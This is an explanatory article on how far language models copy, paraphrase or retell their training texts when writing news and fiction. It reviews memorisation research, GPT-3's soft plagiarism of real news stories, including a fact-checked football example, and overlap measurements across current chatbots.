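# Recycled stories: how far language models copy or retell their training texts when they write news and fiction

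## How language models come to repeat their training text

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of existing writing, its training data, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that writing well. Most of the sentences a trained model produces have never been written before. But when a user requests a news report or a short story, the model sometimes returns a text from its training data, whether word for word, lightly changed, or retold in different sentences. All three count as recycling, because the output reuses the wording or content of a particular training text.

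Training data come mostly from the web. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages, and filter it. The archive includes news sites and their old articles. Developers also add books, often whole. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) draws on Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers, including Meta, used for training.

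### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) imagine a model whose training data includes many fairy tales. After "once upon a", it might give "time" a probability of 95%. The other 5% is divided among all the other tokens, with a little going to "midnight" if the training data also included Poe's "The Raven".

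The model usually picks the next token by a random draw, so the same prompt can produce a different text each time. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature makes "time" nearly certain, while a high one gives "midnight" a better chance. Top-p sampling limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen share, say 90%.

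The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the preceding text in place. For a continuation of 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability that a model reproduces a 50-token passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a 50% chance, the passage would appear about once in a quadrillion tries. At 90% per token it would appear about once in 200 tries, and at 99% about 60% of the time. So a model will regularly reproduce 50 tokens in a row only when the right token is close to certain at nearly every step.

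In a memorised passage, one token is far more likely than all the others at each step. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and took the most likely token each time. This held at every step as the model completed the name "Dursley" and continued with the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. From a short snippet of that opening, the same model generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. Most of the differences were in formatting and American spelling.

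Harry Potter is an extreme case. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with publicly available weights, and most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Lemley and Cooper also tried Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was certainly in Llama's training data. They got a plausible pastiche that didn't follow the book's text. But it contained the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt, so the weights had retained something of the novel.

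### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, wrote their definition of memorisation with lawyers in mind. A model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact or exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A copy with a changed comma still counts as near-exact. Stock phrases are excluded because they are not substantial, and habits that thousands of texts share, such as putting the main event in the first sentence of a news story, are excluded because they are not specific to one piece. The definition applies however the copy is extracted, and even if nobody ever extracts it.

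Regurgitation is when a model outputs a copy of its training text, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user set out to get the copy. Both happen when the model is running, whereas memorisation happens earlier, in training. A company can therefore put a filter on its chatbot and stop much of the regurgitation while the memorised text stays in the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann loosely compare this to Google Books, which holds scans of complete books but shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds some pages.

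The distinction between memorisation and extraction soon came up in court. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and printed passages in which GPT-4 had continued one of its articles, an investigation of New York's taxi trade, for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts and that ordinary users don't behave this way. That may well be right about extraction, but the model must still have memorised the text, because the prompts did not contain the rest of the article. This inference fails only if the prompt supplies the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable chatbot will repeat any passage a user pastes in, including one written after its training ended.

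Ordinary learning is everything else the model takes from its data, and it is by far the larger part. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. No such scene exists in any film, so the generator can't have copied it and instead combined what it had learned about Darth Vader, bicycles and accidents. They classify this as generalisation, but add that the likeness to the film character may still matter for copyright.

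### Why repeated passages stick

In training, the program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens of a passage and adjusts the weights to make those tokens slightly more likely in that context. When the same opening always leads to the same continuation, each further copy makes that continuation more likely.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how repetition in the training data affects copying. They generated large amounts of text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, small by today's standards, and counted how often strings from the training data appeared. A string that occurred ten times in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string that occurred once. If the models had reproduced strings in proportion to their frequency in the data, it would have appeared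 only ten times as often. A model whose developers had removed repeated passages from the data before training produced about 20 times less training text.

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, grouped sequences by the number of copies in the training data, from 2 to 900. The amount they could extract from the models rose steadily with the logarithm of that number. They could extract a few sequences that had only a handful of copies, so removing duplicates reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it.

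Both teams studied duplicates already in the training data, so their results may partly reflect that the passages people copy most are also the easiest to predict. Newer experiments avoid this problem by inserting copies deliberately. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, including excerpts from out-of-copyright books, each appearing between 1 and 128 times. They could extract little of the excerpts that had few copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages up to 256 times and compared training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger set, so memorization depends on a passage's share of the data. This is somewhat reassuring about commercial models, whose training sets are far larger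 (Llama 3's had 15 trillion tokens).

When a passage appears in training also affects how well the model memorises it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey from three months before *Hubble*, had found little research on this. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had not memorised passages planted only in the first quarter of training, and that it memorised those from the last quarter best.

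News is unusually repetitive because agencies sell one story to many outlets, reporters quote the same official statement in full, and other sites re-post the result. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that near-duplicates made up 13.63% of RealNews, a large collection of news articles, against 3.04% of the general web collection C4 and 0.39% of a set of Wikipedia text. Developers usually delete identical pages, but this doesn't remove an agency story republished under a new headline. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared news passages from a standard reading test with RealNews and often found a longer version of the same passage there.

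Famous writing is also copied through quotation. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, mentions Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech as a text that recurs far more than most. Text from popular novels appears in reviews, study guides, fan sites and pirated editions, and *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), another survey, reports that how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised passages correlated with how often those passages appeared on the web. Fame by itself seems to add little. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure books into training data equally often, their smaller model memorised both equally well, and the larger one memorised the popular ones only slightly better. Copies also come from sources other than web quotation. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), about 61% of the book passages extracted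 from models did not turn up in two web collections of over 8 trillion tokens, but 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen.

Training text also repeats events in different words, and the effect of this is less obvious than that of repeated wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on several paraphrases of each of a set of artificial biographies, never on exact repeats, and the models could still supply the facts. With many repetitions, the larger of these models did better from a person's name alone than a model trained on identical copies. If news behaves like these biographies, which nobody has shown directly, models should be unlikely to copy the wording of a story that fifty outlets report in their own words, but very able to retell it.

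### From identical wording to shared events

Recycled text can resemble its source closely or loosely. Suppose the training data contained a local news report about a barge and a bridge (invented for this example) that began with the sentence in the top row below.

| What the output shares with the source | Name | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | Verbatim copying | A barge carrying 400 tonnes of gravel struck the Ostrey footbridge on Tuesday night, cutting the village off from its only school. |
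| Nearly identical wording | Near-verbatim copying | A barge carrying 400 tonnes of gravel hit the Ostrey footbridge late on Tuesday, cutting the village off from its only school. |
| The sentence's content, in other words or another order | Paraphrase copying | Ostrey's children lost their way to school on Tuesday night, when a gravel barge with a 400-tonne load ran into the footbridge. |
| Events or characters only | Non-literal copying | Parents in Ostrey have begun rowing their children to class, now that a cargo boat has wrecked the bridge. |

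A search for identical strings catches the first sentence and probably the second, which keeps long runs of the original words. It misses the third and fourth. When a model retells a real report in this way, as if the story were newly written, the result is soft plagiarism, which repeats the source's events and details but not its wording.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorisation covers only the first two rows, since a paraphrase is not a near-exact copy. That is a sensible limit for a legal definition, but it means a model can recycle an article it hasn't memorised in this sense. The rows are ordered only by how far the wording is from the source. A retold exclusive may take far more from its source than a copied sentence of boilerplate.

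### Memorised, plagiarised or infringing

People who ask whether a model "stole" a text are usually asking several things at once.

A model has memorised a text if the text is stored in its weights. Experiments can show this by extracting the text, but a failed extraction doesn't prove that the text isn't there. Plagiarism means presenting another writer's words or work as new. A program has no intention to deceive, so the charge of plagiarism applies to the output, or to the person who publishes it under their own name. Courts decide whether copying infringes copyright, which protects a writer's expression but not the facts.

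Memorisation, copyright infringement and plagiarism are separate questions. ChatGPT has regurgitated the alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which is memorisation but not wrongdoing. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that a model could regurgitate Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* without infringing copyright, because the novel is in the public domain. A student who handed in that output as an original story would still be plagiarising. Even where memorisation is clear, judges disagree about its legal consequences for the model itself. Lemley and Cooper contrast a Munich court, which held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, with an English court, which held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

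A reporter might spend months establishing why the Ostrey barge was off course, and a chatbot might later tell the same story in its own words without mentioning the reporter. A copyright claim would be hard to win because the findings are facts, but most editors would call it plagiarism if a colleague did the same. A test for memorised strings would find nothing, because the wording is new.

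## Soft plagiarism: what GPT-3 did when asked for news

The term "soft plagiarism" comes from *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), a study of how well GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, could write stories. An earlier draft was titled *Can Very Large Pretrained Language Models Learn Storytelling With A Few Examples?* (2023). Readers rated GPT-3's stories so highly, sometimes above the human originals, that the researchers investigated where its material came from.

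### The storytelling experiment

Xie and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-001, which has 175 billion weights, and ran it before OpenAI released the next version on 15 March 2022. They gave it no extra training on stories. Each request contained two or three human-written examples, then the beginning of a new story for GPT-3 to continue. They compared it with much smaller models that researchers had trained specially for storytelling.

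The prompts came from three collections. ROCStories holds 98,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. GPT-3 got the first sentence of a story and wrote the other four. Given "the boy cried", for instance, it wrote that he cried because his parents were divorcing. WritingPrompts holds 303,000 stories from a Reddit forum, where users write stories based on ideas that other users post. In one idea, Cthulhu, a monstrous god from horror fiction, phones you because he needs a lift. In GPT-3's story, he promises to text his flight number.

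The third collection was news from CNN. Xie and colleagues call the input a "title", but their printed examples show that GPT-3 got the article's opening sentence, where a reporter puts the who, what and where.

Three paid crowdworkers scored each story from 1 to 5 on five aspects, using 20 openings from each collection. On CNN news, GPT-3 scored higher than the real articles on coherence (4.52 against 4.10), relevance to the opening (4.58 against 4.23) and common sense (4.60 against 4.18). Its lead on grammar was small enough to be chance. The real articles scored higher only on interest, by about half a point. Fifteen colleagues of the researchers, 14 of them PhD students, then scored a new set of stories and also preferred GPT-3 overall.

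Xie and colleagues did not take this as proof that GPT-3 writes better news than CNN's journalists. Its stories averaged 150 words and the real ones about 500, and short texts are easier to read. They also suspected that many of the details came straight from real reports. None of the five questions concerned truth, so a reader who had never heard of the event would have had no reason to mark down a false date or a made-up quotation.

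### Two checks for copying

To test the suspicion, the researchers first ran GPT-3's continuations, without the beginnings, through iThenticate, commercial plagiarism software that measures how much of a text matches web pages, scholarly articles and news. The similarity score was 4% for ROCStories, 3% for WritingPrompts and 14% for CNN.

According to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), scores below 10% to 15% are ordinary for work that contains no plagiarism, so the news stories, at 14%, are at the top of the normal range. Some of that 14% may come from the prompt rather than from memory. GPT-3 often repeated its prompt, and iThenticate would match the repeated words to the original article.

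Software that looks for matching strings can't find a story retold in new words, so Xie and colleagues drew ten of GPT-3's CNN stories and ten of its WritingPrompts stories at random and searched the web by hand for their keywords, names and longer phrases. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) had already found this kind of reuse in the older model GPT-2. Xie and colleagues found that seven of the ten news stories were based on real ones, with names, the origins of incidents and prison sentences mostly correct, and that one of the ten fiction stories retold a story on Wikipedia. They did not search for the ROCStories outputs.

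### The Racing Santander boycott

One of the news stories they print is about a Spanish football match. On Thursday 30 January 2014, after months without wages, the players of Racing Santander walked onto the pitch for the second leg of a Copa del Rey quarter-final against Real Sociedad, linked arms in the centre circle and refused to play. FourFourTwo's *Santander players threaten Copa boycott* reported that their captain, Mario Fernández, had read out a statement on the Monday before, threatening the boycott unless the club's board resigned. Associated Press (2014) described spectators chanting "Don't play!" According to Sports Business Daily (2014), the referee called the match off after 40 seconds. The next day the Spanish football federation barred the club from the following season's cup and fined it €3,000.

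GPT-3's prompt was the first sentence, word for word, of CNN's *Soccer* (2014), which ran under the headline "Soccer: Team banned for protest". That sentence already included the two clubs, the quarter-final, the "bizarre" on-pitch boycott and the ban. The table lists what GPT-3 added and compares it with the CNN report, Football España (2014) and a later article, FourFourTwo's *Santander banned from next year's Copa del Rey*. "Invented" means that none of these reports contains anything similar.

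| What GPT-3 added | What reporters wrote in 2014 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The players were owed several months' wages | Football España also reported several months without pay | True |
| The federation acted through its competition committee | CNN named the same committee | True |
| Racing's offence was failing to appear | CNN quoted the federation on the "non-appearing club" | True |
| Real Sociedad won the tie by default | The federation awarded them the tie | True |
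| The boycott took place on Wednesday | Thursday | Wrong |
| It was the first leg, at the Anoeta stadium in San Sebastián | The second leg, at El Sardinero in Santander | Wrong |
| The players refused to take the field | They took the field and linked arms | Wrong |
| The referee gave up after about 45 minutes | Within a minute or so | Wrong |
| Real Sociedad would next meet Real Madrid or Valencia | Barcelona | Wrong |
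| Racing were bottom of the first division | Joint top of the third tier | Wrong |
| David Lafuente was captain and led the protest | Mario Fernández was captain | Wrong |
| The default win was by 3–0 | No score for the abandoned match | Invented |
| The wording of the federation's statement | A different statement | Invented |
| The club attacked the ban on its website | Nothing | Invented |
| The club released a video of the protest | Nothing | Invented |

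The club may have posted a video that reporters ignored, but the quotations are harder to excuse. GPT-3 wrote two long ones, and the one from the club contradicts itself. In it the players were prepared to play but, a sentence later, were unable to because nobody had paid them. Reporters quoted the coach, Paco Fernández, who is missing from GPT-3's story. CNN quoted him as calling the match "the biggest game of our lives" and Associated Press as calling it "the most important game of our lives", presumably two translations of one remark.

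Several of the errors look like real facts in the wrong place. GPT-3 named the wrong leg and the wrong stadium, but the two are consistent, because the clubs had played the first leg at Anoeta, Real Sociedad's home ground. CNN mentioned that Racing had been relegated twice in a row, so the club had recently been in the first division, and GPT-3 may have drawn on coverage from those years. GPT-3 also left out the point of the protest. The players wanted their own president, Ángel Lavín, to go, but GPT-3's version doesn't mention a president and has the club defending its players against the federation.

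This leaves less recycling than one would expect in a published example. A football fan could guess all four true additions from the words "crisis club" and a knowledge of how cups work. GPT-3 may have taken them from its training texts, but we can't tell from its output.

Another of the printed stories is much stronger evidence. It opens with a former University of Virginia lacrosse player receiving 23 years in prison for killing his ex-girlfriend. That sentence, presumably the prompt, names neither of them. GPT-3 then named George Huguely V and Yeardley Love, which it could not have done by guessing, and gave the month of the killing, May 2010. But the story also contains a courtroom statement and a threatening email, both in quotation marks, and Xie and colleagues don't indicate whether either is genuine. After the Racing Santander quotations, I would want to see the court record before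 believing them.

### A working definition and its hard cases

Xie and colleagues write that GPT-3 tends to "(soft) 'plagiarise'" real stories when it writes news, without directly copying the source. They never define soft plagiarism formally. The basic idea is retelling a particular source in new words, and the two examples suggest that the retold details must also come from somewhere other than the prompt or common knowledge.

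This definition is hard to apply to news, because reports of the same event have to share facts. Two reporters at El Sardinero would both have written that the players linked arms, and neither would have plagiarised the other. A language model doesn't attend matches, so if it gets an unguessable fact right and the fact wasn't in the request, the fact came from somebody's writing. Taken strictly, the definition would therefore make every accurate news story by a model soft plagiarism. That is too broad, since journalists routinely fill in background from old coverage without naming a source. It is more sensible to count only details that belong to one source, such as a reporter's exclusive finding, a telling observation or the way the writer selected and arranged the material. GPT-3 recalled Huguely's name, but that was hardly plagiarism, because the name was in every report of the trial.

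It is also odd to blame a model for recall here. Given the start of a real news report, GPT-3 could recall what happened, make something up or stop. Xie and colleagues were studying creative writing, so they counted recalled details against the model, but a newspaper reader would much prefer them to invented ones.

Some of the resemblance between GPT-3's stories and the original reports comes from the prompt. The sentence GPT-3 received about Racing Santander contains about half of what a short news item would need, so the finished story would strongly resemble CNN's report even if the model had added nothing. The table therefore counts only GPT-3's additions and leaves out the ban and the opponent. The same caution applies to Xie and colleagues' remark that the prison sentences were faithful, because in the lacrosse story, at least, the 23 years are in the opening sentence GPT-3 was given.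 GPT-3 can also copy from the examples in the request. Asked to continue a story about a manager at KFC, it reproduced one of its sample stories, about a couple who can't agree on a new house.

Xie and colleagues link the Racing Santander story to CNN's report. The prompt also came from that report, so a search on the prompt's keywords was bound to lead back there. Other outlets covered the same ban, including Reuters in *santander banned from kings cup after player protest* (2014) and Euronews in *Spanish footballers don't play ball after not being paid* (Ioannidis, 2014), which included the unpaid wages and the second leg. When many outlets carried the same facts, no one can identify a particular source, and the most anyone can establish is that the model had information about the event.

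Soft plagiarism is easier to judge in fiction than in news. A short story doesn't have to share its events with an existing one, so the single WritingPrompts story that retold a Wikipedia page fits the definition better than most of the seven news stories.

### How much seven out of ten can carry

The samples are tiny. At the usual 95% level, seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and one out of ten with anything from below 1% to about 45%. The difference between news and fiction is more certain than either rate. If GPT-3 had retold real stories equally often in both, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would come up only about 2% of the time.

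But every CNN prompt was the first sentence of a true report, while the WritingPrompts ideas were mostly fantasy. A human reporter who finished the same ten CNN articles accurately would have scored ten out of ten for soft plagiarism. Xie and colleagues had no human baseline, and they don't explain how close a story had to be to a real one to count. If the seven included the Racing Santander story, which got seven details wrong and four right, the standard was loose.

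They also had no access to GPT-3's training data, so a web search could find articles that resembled the output but couldn't establish that the model had seen them. It had probably seen many of the CNN articles, because they come from a 2015 research dataset of 311,000 stories and had had years to spread across the web. That made recall easier, so the result is weak evidence about news that broke after a model's training ended, which the model could not recall.

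The researchers called the check preliminary. They claimed that GPT-3 can recall details of real stories, which the lacrosse example supports, but left open how much of its writing is creative. They thought the plots of its fiction might also have come from training data in ways their search would miss, and they warned that other models might behave differently, partly because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 further after its initial training on text.

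Nobody seems to have repeated the manual check on a newer model. In the closest work, *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, wrote 92 news stories from simple prompts. Some describe impossible events, such as the basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers after his death. Others describe real events with the wrong time, place or participants, much as GPT-3 did with Racing Santander. The stories were meant to test fact-checking, so all of them contain false claims, and they can't show how often models mix real events with wrong details in ordinary use.

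*PlagBench* (2024) is larger, with 46,500 pairs of texts covering scholarly abstracts, stories and news. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 produced the plagiarised versions by copying verbatim, paraphrasing or summarising. Because the plagiarism was deliberate, the collection is useful for training and testing detectors but doesn't answer the 2022 question of how often a model retells a real report from memory when the user has only asked for a story.

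## Exact copying in everyday generated text

Xie and colleagues searched the web by hand for the sources of twenty stories. Exact copying is much easier to find because a computer can compare strings of characters without understanding them, so researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of texts.

Researchers first choose a reference corpus, the collection of texts that a program searches for matches. The model's own training data is the best choice, but when a company keeps it secret, as most do, researchers use a large sample of the web instead.

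### Finding the longest match

Reading trillions of words from beginning to end for every phrase would take far too long, so the program uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the text at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats with the remaining half. A list of 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 42 halvings.

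*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexed 4.6 trillion tokens in this way. They were the complete training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chatbot whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, makes its training data public. The tool finds the longest match starting at any point in the output with a single lookup. Suppose the model writes "barge hit the footbridge at dawn" and the corpus doesn't contain that phrase. The program finds where the phrase would fall in the list, perhaps between "barge hit the footbridge and sank" and "barge hit the footbridge on Tuesday". Because the list is alphabetical, no other passage in the corpus matches more of the phrase than these neighbours do, so the longest match is "barge hit the footbridge". The program repeats this from every other token in the output. A response of about 450 tokens takes four and a half seconds.

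Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, turned such matches into a single figure, the overlap rate. For each character in a text, the program finds the longest match that includes it. Then:

overlap rate = characters in matches of at least 50 characters ÷ all characters in the text

If a 2,000-character story has three separate matches of 60, 140 and 45 characters, the 45-character match doesn't count, so the overlap rate is (60 + 140) ÷ 2,000, or 10%.

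If the user's request contains a quotation, the model may repeat it. Aerni and colleagues therefore shorten each match by the number of characters it shares with the prompt. A 70-character match that repeats 30 characters from the prompt has a length of 40, which is too short to count.

Forty scattered phrases of 50 characters can give the same overlap rate as one copied passage of 2,000 characters, so Aerni and colleagues also looked at the length of the matches in each text.

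A few years earlier, McCoy and colleagues used a set of tests named RAVEN to measure how much of a model's text is new, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* reports that they found copied passages of 1,000 words but concluded that models do more than copy and can combine familiar parts into new content. It objects that they never compared the "new" content directly with the training texts, so nobody knows how much of it was plagiarised.

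### Ordinary requests

OpenAI had said regurgitation was rare unless someone deliberately tried to cause it. Aerni and colleagues tested this claim with 3,696 realistic prompts, such as "Write a travel blog post about Rwanda." The prompts covered 15 tasks, and for one task of each kind the researchers also collected human-written texts.

| Kind of writing | Tasks | Prompts | Human texts for comparison |
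|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | Reddit story ideas, travel blogs, personal blogs, fictional letters, satire | 1,080 | Stories that Reddit users wrote from the same ideas |
| Expository | Reddit requests for simple explanations, news of events before and after the model's training, tutorials, encyclopedia articles | 1,080 | Reddit users' answers to the same questions |
| Argumentative | Essays, film reviews, book reviews, recommendation letters, statements of purpose | 1,536 | 4,388 film reviews on the website IMDb |

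They ran the prompts through eleven models: three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 family and Meta's Llama 3.1, and two of Google's Gemini 1.5. The reference corpus was 10 terabytes of web text up to March 2022. The averages weight each task within a kind of writing equally, so the 20 prompts for satire count as much as the 1,000 Reddit story ideas.

The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus, and was above 10% for all the Claude and Llama models. Lowering the temperature to zero hardly changed the result. Aerni and colleagues also found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations between users and older chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on their choice of prompts.

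The kind of writing affected overlap more than the choice of model did. Expository texts had between three and ten times as much overlap as creative ones, and every expository task, including news, produced more than every creative task. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap, while half of the stories written from Reddit ideas contained no match of 50 characters. Overlap in news was nearly twice as high when the event had happened before the model's training ended.

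Long matches were rare. Almost every text contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100, and about 0.01%, a handful of the roughly 50,000 texts in the main experiment, contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of computer code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Code was common among the longest matches, even though there were no programming tasks. A few answers matched almost entirely because the model had joined several long passages from different places. Asking for original text lowered the average amount of copying but did not eliminate long copies.

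When writing news, the models often reproduced quotations from their training texts. One wrote "Spain is living through a sad day" and added "Rajoy said", evidently copying a report about the former Spanish prime minister Mariano Rajoy. Copying is useful here because editors want quotations to be exact. But the models credited some quotations correctly and others to the wrong speaker or to nobody, and a reader can't tell which are correct without looking up each one.

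### People writing to the same prompts

Any writer will sometimes produce 50 characters that somebody has already published, so a model's overlap rate means little without a human baseline. For theirs, Aerni and colleagues used only human texts posted in or after May 2024. These could not have been in any model's training data or in the reference corpus, so no text could be counted as a copy of itself.

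The median overlap rate for people was zero in all three comparisons, so at least half of the human texts contained no match of 50 characters. The models' medians were as high as 7.5%. Among the models, only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only for stories. The models' averages were also higher than the human averages in stories and explanations.

Film reviews were an exception. The median overlap in human-written reviews was zero, but the average was more than 7%. Aerni and colleagues checked by hand all 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched, and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites. These reviewers had plagiarised, and they copied more thoroughly than the models, whose overlap was spread over many texts in small pieces.

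Plagiarism on this scale probably doesn't explain the whole average. The 135 reviews are about 3% of the 4,388, so if every review counts equally, they add at most three percentage points to an average of more than seven. The rest must come from reviews with less overlap, whose writers may have copied a paragraph or used phrases common in film criticism.

The comparison also lacks news reports written by people. Reporters reuse agency copy and official statements, so their overlap rate would presumably be higher than that of people explaining things on Reddit. Without a human baseline for news, we can't tell how much of the overlap in the models' news stories is unusual.

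### Rare strings and stock phrases

Two writers can easily produce the same 50 characters, or about nine words, by chance. Aerni and colleagues give examples, cut off at exactly 50 characters. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a few web pages. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Both count equally towards the overlap rate.

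Fiction and news each have stock phrases. Claude 3 Haiku wrote "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across" and GPT-4o-mini wrote "The sun was setting, casting a warm orange glow ov". Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the journalist's formula "officials, speaking on condition of anonymity, cl". Gemini 1.5 Flash's "which made landfall near Rockport on Friday, Aug" is more specific and probably comes from reports of Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in August 2017.

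Aerni and colleagues checked whether matches were mostly ordinary phrases by using a small language model to measure perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to the model. Matching strings were more predictable, with a median perplexity of 282, compared with 370 for other strings of the same length, as one would expect if many are stock phrases. The gap was wider in human writing, where the medians were 278 and 415.

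A longer minimum removes more stock phrases but also discards genuine copies. The 2,000-character story above has an overlap rate of 12.25% with a minimum of 40 characters, 10% with 50, 7% with 100, and zero with 150. Studies of extraction usually set the minimum at 50 tokens, about 150 to 200 characters. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives some support for that choice. For sentences that did not occur whole in a model's training data, partial matches averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, but the longest was 49.

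OLMoTrace deals with the problem by ranking matches by rarity instead of by length alone. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in a match, so a match counts as rare if it is long, contains unusual words, or both. It keeps only the rarest matches, about 23 for a typical response. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but the documents they found that way were less relevant to the response.

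### What a sample of the web misses

Aerni and colleagues' reference corpus ended in March 2022, while most of the models' training data ran to August 2023 or later. If a model had copied a whole news story from 2023, the program would have found only the parts that repeated older text. The companies may also have trained on private sources that no web sample contains. The overlap rates are therefore lower bounds on how much of the models' output matches their training data.

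A model can produce a common phrase without having memorised any particular page, so the amount the models had memorised could be lower than these figures. Even a match in the real training data doesn't identify the source. Asked for a story in the style of Tolkien, an OLMo chatbot wrote "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace linked the words to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. Bilbo shouts the same line in the first *Hobbit* film, so it must appear on many pages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a document caused the output it matches.

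Searching the complete training data removes the guesswork about dates and private sources, but it takes a lot of storage and processor time. Barmina and colleagues indexed about 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 3 32B, the successor to OLMo 2. The index required 52 terabytes of storage and 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

### Newer models

Aerni and colleagues used only models from 2024 in their main experiment. Researchers have since looked for exact matches in the output of newer models, but with narrower tests.

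Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test for copying in generated fiction, in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 short stories from Books3, had a model work out a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five newer models. They counted the generated stories that shared a run of 13 words, roughly 75 characters, with the human story behind the prompt, and adjusted for chance matches between unrelated stories.

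| Model | Stories sharing a 13-word run with the original |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.43% |

These rates are low, especially since the generated stories averaged about 4,500 words and the prompts pointed the models towards the originals. The strongest cases involved often-reprinted classics, including *The Yellow Wallpaper*, *Heart of Darkness* and *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow*. But the program compared each story with only one human story, so it would have missed a paragraph copied from any other book. The rates therefore aren't comparable with those of Aerni and colleagues.

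In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) searched a web corpus of about 1.4 trillion tokens for matches with 100 short stories by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. They wanted to know whether readers find stories with fewer matches more creative. The paper reports the correlation between matches and perceived creativity, but not how much of the stories matched.

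*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tests a more recent model, GPT-6 Sol, but on research papers. The study gave several GPT models the title and abstract of a real paper, had them write their own version, and looked for runs of 8 and 13 words shared with the rest of the original. The shared strings included paper titles and a widely reported table of statistics, which many papers repeat.

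None of these studies had a current commercial chatbot write news, which is a serious omission because news had more overlap than fiction in 2024.

The open models can be tested more strictly because their full training data can be searched. Barmina and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models everyday sentences to continue, then searched each model's training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.4% and 0.9% of the continuations contained a match. The share rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% when the sentences resembled the training data more closely, and to between 9% and 13.6% when the prompt was the opening of a training document.

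Of the texts OLMo 3 generated without a prompt, 41% contained such a match. Most of the long matches were coding exercises and other code. One of the smaller models, trained partly on Danish texts, tended to produce formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers. The models sometimes continued everyday sentences with passages from the Bible.

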